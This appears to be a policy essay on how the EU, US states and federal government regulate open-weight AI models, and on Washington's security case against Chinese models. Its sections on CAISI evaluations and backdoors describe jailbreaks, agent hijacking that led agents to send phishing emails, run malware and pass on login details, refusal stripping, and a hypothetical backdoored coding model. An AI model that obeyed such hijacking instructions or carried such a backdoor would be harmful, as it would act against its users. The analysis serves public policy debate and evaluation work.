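The EU AI Act is the only one of these rules that explicitly favours open weights. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to write two sets of technical documentation, one for regulators and one for companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from writing either set if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of closed models must write both sets of documentation, regardless of their size.

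The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the exemption no longer applies to it. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can argue to the European Commission that its model does not pose systemic risk. These duties are formally the same for open and closed models, but an open-weight developer has to do most of the work before it releases the weights.

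Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the exemption also excludes models whose licences impose restrictions based on a company's number of users. Meta's Llama licence restricts competitors with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama 3.1 405B wouldn't be exempt even if it were below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is below the threshold, so it would be exempt if its licence qualifies.

### What SB 1047 would have required

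The version of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that went to the governor covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol and secure the model against theft and misuse. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model in any form.

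The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which it defined as stopping training and the operation of any copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Meta, for example, would have had to be able to switch off a covered model on its own servers, but not the copies on other people's machines.

The clauses on derivatives were harder on open-weight developers. A developer also had to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model would not cause critical harm, and its tests had to account for changes made after training, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. Responsibility passed to someone else only if they fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. That much compute is nearly 80% of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch. Hardly anyone fine-tunes on that scale, so the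 original developer would have remained responsible for almost every modified version.

The definition of a derivative seems to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude a $200 fine-tuning run like the one in the hackathon study of Llama 2. The omission would probably not have helped a careless developer, who still had to test for cheap modifications before releasing the original model.

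Developers also had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance every year for as long as the model remained in public use or available for public use. A closed lab could end this duty by retiring the model, but an open-weight developer could not, because other people would keep copies in circulation.

Other parts of the bill protected open-weight developers. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model. This was a generous version of marginal risk, because a developer could point to smaller open-weight models as well as to textbooks. The bill reserved one of the nine seats on its supervisory board for a member of the open-source community and barred anyone with a financial interest in a regulated company from serving. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the state could fine a developer only if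 its carelessness caused or materially enabled critical harm, and otherwise a court could only order it to change its conduct. But the bill's text also allowed fines where a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation ($10 million for a $100 million model) and 30% for later ones.

### The opponents' claims and the drafts they were reading

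Much of the argument over SB 1047 was about requirements that kept changing. The spring draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), exempted developers from most duties if, before training, they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that their model had a hazardous capability or would come close to one. A later draft by the California Legislature required "reasonable assurance" instead. An Assembly committee then proposed dropping this exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final text used "reasonable care", the standard courts already apply to ordinary negligence.

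In The Batch in June 2024, Andrew Ng objected that the bill's "hazardous capability" test could make a developer liable if anyone used its model to do great harm, and that no developer could guarantee this would not happen. He was largely right about the bill as it then stood. Nobody can rule out that a general-purpose tool will help a criminal, least of all before building it. The final bill did not require a guarantee, and a developer that had tested carefully and followed its protocol would have had a good defence even if somebody later misused the model. Ng's deeper objection, that the law should regulate harmful uses rather than the technology, applied to every version of the bill.

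Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that August that the "kill switch" would frighten people away from building on open models, because the developer might have to delete them. The final definition does not support this, since it covers only what the developer controls. The summaries of the earlier drafts described a full shutdown without that limit, so a reader who relied on them could reasonably have worried. Li also feared that the bill would harm university research. No university was spending $100 million to train a model, but many academics depended on models from companies such as Meta, and their work would have suffered if the bill had made those companies stop releasing them.

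Meta argued that the bill would make developers who published their models liable for what other people did with them. After the bill was amended, this criticism remained stronger than the others. If a covered model contained dangerous knowledge, a closed lab might have complied by using filters and account checks, but Meta would have had to make the knowledge hard to recover or keep the weights private. The criticism was much weaker for models without such knowledge, which Meta could have published after testing. The bill would not have applied to Llama 3.1 405B at all.

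The investors at a16z said that the bill would crush start-ups. That criticism fit the first drafts better, because they also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. As training became more efficient, that clause would have covered cheaper and cheaper models, perhaps including DeepSeek's. The legislature replaced it with the $100 million minimum training cost. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but it could not have lowered the dollar figure. A start-up that fine-tuned someone else's model for less than $10 million would have had no duties as a developer.

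Scott Wiener, the bill's author, also disputed a claim that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. He attributed the claim to a16z and the start-up investor Y Combinator. Earlier drafts did make it perjury to lie in a safety certificate, but an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have been perjury. The final bill removed the perjury provision.

So the opponents were often describing real features of earlier drafts, and their pressure probably helped change them. The fair objection to the final bill was narrower. The bill made open release riskier for the few companies able to train models above the threshold, and the more dangerous the model, the greater the risk to the company.

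Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it covered only large, expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. A law that met this objection could have reached more open-weight developers than the bill would have.

### Three state laws built on disclosure

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to the vetoed bill. An analysis by the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. It lists no AI developer as a source.

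California's SB 53, as recorded in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish a short report when it deploys the model. If the company and its affiliates also earned more than $500 million the year before, it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments with each release. Publishing weights counts as deployment because the act defines "deploy" to include letting others copy or modify a model. The duty to secure weights applies only to "unreleased" ones, a word OpenAI also used in its 2026 federal proposal. The act has no shutdown duty, clause on derivatives or ban on risky releases.

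An open-weight developer can do nearly all of this as easily as a closed one. The main exception is reporting incidents, because a closed lab may see an attack in its own logs, while an open-weight developer may learn about it from news reports. But the 15-day period begins only when the developer discovers the incident, so the law doesn't penalize it for failing to report incidents it doesn't know about.

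SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. It disregards the risk from information that people can get elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Llama). A developer can no longer argue that its model adds nothing because another open-weight model already gives the same answer. This guards against many small increases in risk adding up to a large one. It also departs from the NTIA's approach, which compares a release with the weights already in circulation. The difference has had little practical effect because SB 53 requires only disclosure, but it would matter a great deal if a later law used the same definition to block releases.

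A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $2 billion a year selling access has to publish a safety framework, but one that uses the same compute, publishes the weights and earns $100 million a year from consulting does not. The revenue test therefore tends to favour companies that give models away. Meta is an exception because its advertising income counts, even if it earns nothing from Llama.

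New York began with a tougher law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It also counted a smaller model as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from one. Distillation is a common way to make cheap models that people can run themselves, so this clause could have covered many more open-weight releases, though only from developers that had also passed the $100 million threshold.

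Hochul signed the law on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The March 2026 amendments replaced the spending test with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, no longer mentions distillation.

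Hochul's memorandum also said that when someone else has modified an open-weight model, the developer's incident report could explain the limits of what the developer knew. The amended law's reporting section doesn't contain that statement, but it does let a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

Illinois went furthest, becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the law and with its own framework. The auditor does not decide whether the model is safe enough to publish, so an open-weight developer should not fail merely because it can't recall its model.

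OpenAI and Anthropic both supported this bill, the Daily Herald reported. An accuser could plausibly say that they were welcoming a cost they could easily afford, but only companies that earn over $500 million a year have to pay for an audit, and the two labs will be among the first.

The Illinois definition leaves some doubt about whether it covers people who build on open weights. California and New York cover a developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Illinois covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications count the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. The natural reading is still that Illinois does not cover a company that adds a little training to someone else's model. A cautious lawyer might want written confirmation of that,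 but a start-up would be exempt from the heavier duties anyway because of its low revenue.

### What compliance has cost

There is little evidence that these laws have harmed open-weight developers. New York's law does not apply until January 2027, Illinois phases in its duties during 2027 and 2028, and California's SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. In New York, the fines for failing to file reports apply only to large developers.

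Staff time, legal advice and audits may cost more than the fines. These expenses burden a company that has just crossed $500 million much more than Google or Meta, so they favour the largest companies over medium-sized ones, whether their models are open or closed. New York and Illinois also charge large developers fees to help pay for running the system.

In the clearest case of a withheld release, Meta said in July 2024 that it would keep its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The dispute was mainly about data-protection law and Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts for training. The same month, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, although it was well above the threshold in the AI Act, whose duties for such models were about a year away. If the Act had been the obstacle, Meta would have had more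 reason to hold back this larger text model.

Developers also disagreed about how burdensome the European rules were. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code to help companies comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it, saying that it went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. Mistral, a far smaller company that also publishes weights, signed it, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mistral's signature suggests that an open-weight developer can accept the code, though compliance may still be expensive.

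### The order that switched off a closed model

The harshest measure the US government has taken against particular American models applied to a closed lab. On 12 June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Five Democratic senators recounted the episode in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose it, and officials later described it as a narrow way around the models' safeguards. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls completely on 30 June.

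This order is hard to reconcile with the idea that closed labs have captured their regulators. It was possible only because the models were closed. American export law has tended not to restrict published weights. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have controlled exports of weights for closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

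The senators argued that sudden orders like this push customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, which is suggestive, though many other things move share prices. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who thought that price and the freedom to fine-tune mattered more but agreed that unpredictable policy made things worse. The order damaged a closed lab and may have helped its open rivals.

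### Federal testing and the bills in Congress

An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary system in which the government can examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch. The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework but did not disclose its contents, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it treated open weights differently. A 30-day review would make more sense for an open release than for a closed one, because a developer can't fix faults in copies that people have already downloaded.

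Critics have better grounds for suspicion in how the framework was drafted than in its known terms. Gioino reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic saw a draft in July and submitted edits. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies but did not name them. If open-weight developers had no comparable chance to comment, closed labs could have shaped the tests to suit their own products, and the secrecy makes this hard to check.

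A bill under negotiation in the Senate would go further. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws and apply only to the most advanced models. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have such models, so on that description the first developers to face a veto would mainly be those with closed models. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, and reports of the bill's terms did not mention open weights.

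If an open-weight developer caught up, much would depend on whether the government tested models with their safeguards on or off. Officials would also have to decide whether a bad result with the safeguards off should block a closed model.

Several other bills raise questions that California's legislators had to settle in 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026):

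- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order could stop a developer from distributing weights but could not retrieve them.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems. Whether an open-weight developer could comply depends on whether "their" systems include copies in other people's hands. SB 1047's final text answered that question with the words "controlled by a developer".
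- Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. A ban of that kind might reach the tools that people use to strip refusals from downloaded models, and so restrict what users do with open weights without restricting their publication.

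## Security tests and national-security arguments against Chinese models

Much of the recent pressure on open weights in Washington has come through measures aimed at Chinese models, separate from the general rules for powerful AI. The shift began in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, after which officials worried that Americans would download Chinese models. In 2023, most critics of open release had worried about criminals and terrorists of any nationality, though some of the officials Andrew Ng met that autumn feared that rival states would download American models.

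Hendrix and Lennett's *Transcript* (2025) records two warnings from Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired a House hearing in April 2025. He said that DeepSeek gave the Chinese Communist Party a "backdoor" to the personal data people share with AI systems, and that the United States would risk its leadership in AI infrastructure if China overtook it in open-weight models. Eight days after the hearing, the House Select Committee on China reported that DeepSeek's app "siphons data back" to China, according to The Japan Times' *DeepSeek poses ‘profound’ security threat, U.S. house panel claims* (2025).

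Like OpenAI's privacy argument of March 2025, the complaint about data applies to DeepSeek's app but not to weights that a company runs on its own machines. People often miss this distinction. An article in War on the Rocks describes Chinese models as "open-weight and free to use", then warns that users' code and business plans will end up in systems that China's security services can reach. In spring 2026 John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, said that Chinese AI companies could give Beijing data they collected from Airbnb and Anysphere, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. But Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its own model on the weights of Moonshot's Kimi, and Moonshot collects no data from copies that others run.

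Five other claims do apply to downloaded weights:

| Claim | Does it come from openness? | Does it come from Chinese origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak resistance to malicious requests | Partly, since users can strip the refusals from any open-weight model | No, it depends on how the developer trained the model |
| Censorship | No, and holders of the weights can try to train it out | Yes |
| Hidden backdoors | No, a closed model could also have one | Yes, because the fear is of orders from Beijing |
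| Theft by distillation | No, closed developers can do it too | No, though the firms accused are Chinese |
| Strategic dependence | No, holding the weights reduces it | Yes |

### DeepSeek's resistance to malicious requests

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

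CAISI made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, which is wording that gets around a model's training to refuse. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also gave agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

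The hijacking result should worry a bank that wants R1 to read its customers' emails, because a stranger could send an email that makes the bank's agent act against the bank. The 94% figure matters to a business whose customers might try to misuse its chatbot. It is much less useful for judging the risk from a determined attacker, who can download the weights and remove the refusals entirely, and who could do the same to gpt-oss with little trouble.

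The evaluation has other limits:

- The results apply to three versions from one developer, and not to every Chinese or open-weight model, as TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) pointed out.
- CAISI's summary gives one jailbreak figure for the American models together. A separate figure for gpt-oss, which is American and open-weight, would help to show whether openness had anything to do with the difference.
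- The summary says how many times more often DeepSeek's agents obeyed, but not how often. A rise from 1% to 12% would be less alarming than one from 8% to 96%.
- A company that hosts DeepSeek's weights can add its own filters, which CAISI's tests of the weights did not measure.

CAISI also had a political task, because President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. Its summary compared performance and cost as well as security, and quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Being slow or expensive doesn't make a model a security risk. The government's interest in promoting American products is a reason to check the measurements, and outsiders can repeat many of them because the DeepSeek weights and some of the benchmarks are public.

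CAISI has since published some favorable results for a Chinese developer's model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against the model. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

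Part of the remaining gap arises because CAISI's safeguard tests ran the closed American models with the extra filters their developers provide to the public, while GLM-5.2 had only its own training. This fairly compares what each developer supplies, but it understates how well a careful host could safeguard GLM-5.2. The improvement since R1 is good evidence that Chinese open-weight models don't have to be easy to jailbreak or hijack.

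### Censorship

This claim does concern the models' Chinese origin, because Chinese law requires AI companies to censor certain topics. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The effect varies greatly with language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model went along with an average of about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since the DeepSeek evaluation, so the scores from the two evaluations are not comparable.

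A school that uses Kimi to teach Chinese history has good reason to care about political bias in the model's answers. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen to answer customers' questions, has less reason, because few of its guests ask about Taiwan. Open weights make the bias easier to manage, since researchers can test a copy as often as they like and users can try to train the bias out. Users of a closed Chinese model would depend on its developer to fix the bias.

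Claude, a closed American model, may have contributed to the censorship. Anthropic says accounts it traced to DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid those subjects.

### Hidden backdoors

A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. For example, a coding model might write sound code for months, then insert a flaw when its input indicates that the customer is a defence contractor. Someone who trains a model could put a backdoor into the weights, and ordinary tests might never trigger it.

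In a July 2026 letter to Lutnick, Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate intelligence committee, wrote that such backdoors "may be embedded" in Chinese open-weight models and that auditing gives only limited assurance. Citing the consultancy Booz Allen, Cotton (2026) also stated that Chinese models write lower-quality, more vulnerable code when the user is American. If true, this would be the most concrete evidence for the claim about backdoors, though it wouldn't show that a developer intended the difference. Other researchers can check by giving a downloaded model the same task many times and changing only the user's apparent nationality.

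The House inquiry looked for practical harm from American companies' use of Chinese models. Moolenaar, who opened it with Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said at the start that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". Over seven months the committees examined Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash, and held classified briefings. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, their November 2026 report did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data at any of the three.

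That result doesn't rule out backdoors, because the committees looked at only three companies, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no damage to find. But it doesn't support Moolenaar's opening statement either. The report warned that risks were growing and that ordinary evaluations might miss them. Uren (2026), a security columnist, called this part "a bit handwavy" and thought the same was probably true of any AI system. His criticism is fair, because a warning that no test can contradict is weak evidence about Chinese models in particular. The warning can still justify keeping those models out of a missile system, where even a small chance of sabotage would be intolerable.

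DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted. It also checks model files against cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the developer published it, but a file that already contained a backdoor when it was published would also match.

Downloaded weights have one advantage over the Huawei equipment to which OpenAI compared DeepSeek. A supplier can send new software to equipment it has already sold, so a government could order sabotage years later. DeepSeek can't change a copy of R1 that is already on an American server. Beijing would have had to plan a backdoor before the release, or wait for users to install the next version.

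### The distillation allegations

OpenAI and Anthropic made detailed accusations of copying by distillation in February 2026. OpenAI had privately raised concerns about distillation soon after R1's release, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In a 12 February memo to the House China committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work. It said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*).

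Anthropic's allegations came 11 days later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use and vision |
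| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers and censorship-safe replies |

DeepSeek, the company that had alarmed Washington, accounted for less than 1% of the total.

Anthropic said it identified the companies by comparing internet addresses and details attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic published counts, descriptions and one approximate example of a prompt, but not the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check the attributions. The post includes no reply from the three companies.

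In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six firms, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies said that the firms had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that this copying was the core of their development strategy. They also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, saying it left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies' support makes the allegations more credible, but it is unclear how independent that support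 is, since the American labs hold the records of what happened on their own services.

China's Commerce Ministry had rejected the allegations in July and threatened countermeasures. DeepSeek had given a partial account before the February accusations. In a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company said it trained the base version of V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek said it had not included them intentionally. This account concerns the first stage of training, while Anthropic's charge is mostly about reasoning and coding skills, which developers usually improve at later stages, so both could be true.

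The totals don't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying, because a small set of carefully worked solutions can teach a model more about reasoning than a much larger amount of ordinary web text. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3, but copying that many could still matter.

Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to the fake accounts, the breach of its terms and the use of Claude from China, where it doesn't sell access. These objections, like its later complaint about Alibaba, don't depend on whether a model's weights are open.

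Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety problem because distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and releasing them openly then spreads the dangerous abilities. This is plausible, because a company that copies Claude's coding skill doesn't need to copy its refusals. But safeguards depend on what the developer does after distillation. The agencies accuse Z.ai of copying Claude and GPT on a large scale, yet its GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks moderately well.

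The complaint also supports Anthropic's case for limiting chip exports. DeepSeek's success had suggested that the limits were failing. Anthropic argues that they are still worthwhile because the Chinese labs advanced partly by copying, and copying at scale requires advanced chips.

This claim gives the best grounds of the five for suspecting a pretext. Albergotti (2026) argued in an opinion piece, *Washington confronts China’s open-source models*, that the "true problem" was that American labs regard the Chinese models as essentially stolen. Officials had few tools to stop the copying, he wrote, and citing national security was one way to get American companies to stop using the resulting models. If he is right, a commercial grievance lies behind some of the security warnings. But the labs voiced that grievance openly, as OpenAI did when it complained about free-riding by competitors.

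The agencies suggest that American providers send suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them, and alter the answers given to confirmed ones. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation might get worse code and never know why. This is close to what Cotton says Chinese models do to Americans.

### Strategic dependence

The remaining claim is that American companies will come to rely on Chinese models, giving Beijing influence over those companies. A June report by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that wide adoption of the models gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The House report called dependence a deliberate Chinese strategy.

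One reasonable worry about the models' Chinese origin is that Beijing could stop their developers from releasing new weights. Suppose an American company has built its customer service on Qwen, and Beijing forbids Alibaba to publish any more weights. The company can keep using its copy, but a year later its rivals have better models, and it must pay to move to another developer. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology that would include open weights.

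Access to a closed model can end more abruptly, as Fable 5's customers found in June 2026. Open weights therefore limit the harm a hostile supplier can do, but they don't eliminate it.

The usual proposal for reducing this dependence is for American developers to release more open weights. Cotton asked for an open American AI ecosystem to rival China's. In July the House Homeland Security Committee called for stronger American open-weight alternatives. It acknowledged that companies choose Chinese models for practical reasons, including lower cost and avoiding reliance on a few proprietary suppliers. This part of the case against Chinese models supports publishing weights, and closed labs would gain little if the American replacements were also free to download.

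### From dropped restrictions to disclosure

The Trump administration considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*:

1. The Commerce Department could have put several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off American access without a licence.
2. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could have issued an advisory discouraging companies from using Chinese labs' technology.
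3. An executive order could have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.
4. The Commerce Department could have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models, and it circulated draft rules for this within the administration.

The third would have come close to a ban, since no host can honestly guarantee the security of any AI model. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation blocked all four. Closed labs would probably have gained from each, so in 2025 they either lacked the influence their critics describe or did not use it successfully. Interest in restrictions revived in July 2026 after the release of Kimi K3. The labs' critics seized on reports at the time that closed labs or their allies had lobbied for a ban.

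The measures in force by then mainly covered the government's own systems. The Pentagon barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and a Department of Homeland Security order kept it out of civilian agencies. The government enforced the wider policy unevenly. Reuters found in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

Congress then took up the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. The bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This publicity would be useful if it distinguished an app that sends data to China from weights on an American server.

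The House committees' November report made 12 recommendations. They included banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The report did not propose stopping ordinary companies from using the models, and none of the recommendations had become law.

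The committees also recommend a national programme that would give American open-weight developers public computing power, government customers and lawful access to leading American models for training. This is hard to explain as a favour to closed labs, because it could let open-weight developers distil Claude or GPT legally. Uren joked about how strongly lobbyists at OpenAI and Anthropic would object.

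The same month, the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described the plan to Reuters as a way to discourage use without new restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would help customers who object to Chinese models on principle. It would be less help in judging security risks if companies that run Qwen on their own machines had to post the same notice as companies that send customers' messages to Alibaba.

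### Who would obey a ban

A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would reduce dependence and limit the damage from any backdoor, but it would do little about misuse. Webster (2026) observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can download open weights and use them for cyberattacks.

Suppose Congress forbids American companies to use GLM-5.2. Airbnb and DoorDash comply, because they have reputations to protect and lawyers to advise them. A ransomware gang in another country keeps its copy, which already has the refusals removed, and runs it on rented servers outside American control. The gang is already committing crimes, so the ban doesn't deter it. If the ban also covered security work, it would take the model away from defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July breach.

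A ban could still inconvenience some attackers. The largest models need data-centre hardware, and American cloud companies would stop offering banned models, so a gang would have to find a host elsewhere. Cloud companies could inconvenience attackers more directly by checking who rents large amounts of computing power and cutting off customers who use it for attacks. Those checks would also catch a gang that used American weights.

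## The July 2026 dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close enough to the best American systems that the US government considered restrictions. Within two weeks, an OpenAI strategist had publicly described how officials could scare companies away from such models, and the New York Times had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying against them. These episodes are the closest thing on record to direct evidence of the closed labs' motives.

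Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights on 27 July. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end web coding, at roughly 40% lower cost. Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions after three days, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

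A week later, a Semafor column described the early technical verdict on K3 as "meh", because the model was far behind the top models at finding security flaws and used so many tokens that it was not really cheaper. If the column was right, K3 was both less dangerous and less of a competitor, so there was less reason for the safety warnings and less commercial reason to exaggerate them.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling an American model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration had considered sanctions on Chinese companies that steal American intellectual property.

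### Dean Ball's post

Dean W. Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI to lead its work on strategic futures, responded to K3 with a post on X. He warned that if open-weight models won most of the market, the result could be "full AI communism", in which governments provide AI as "digital public infrastructure" rather than a "market product". The Week's *AI* quotes these phrases and also reports that he expected the White House might "create large amounts of regulatory risk around the use of open-weight Chinese models".

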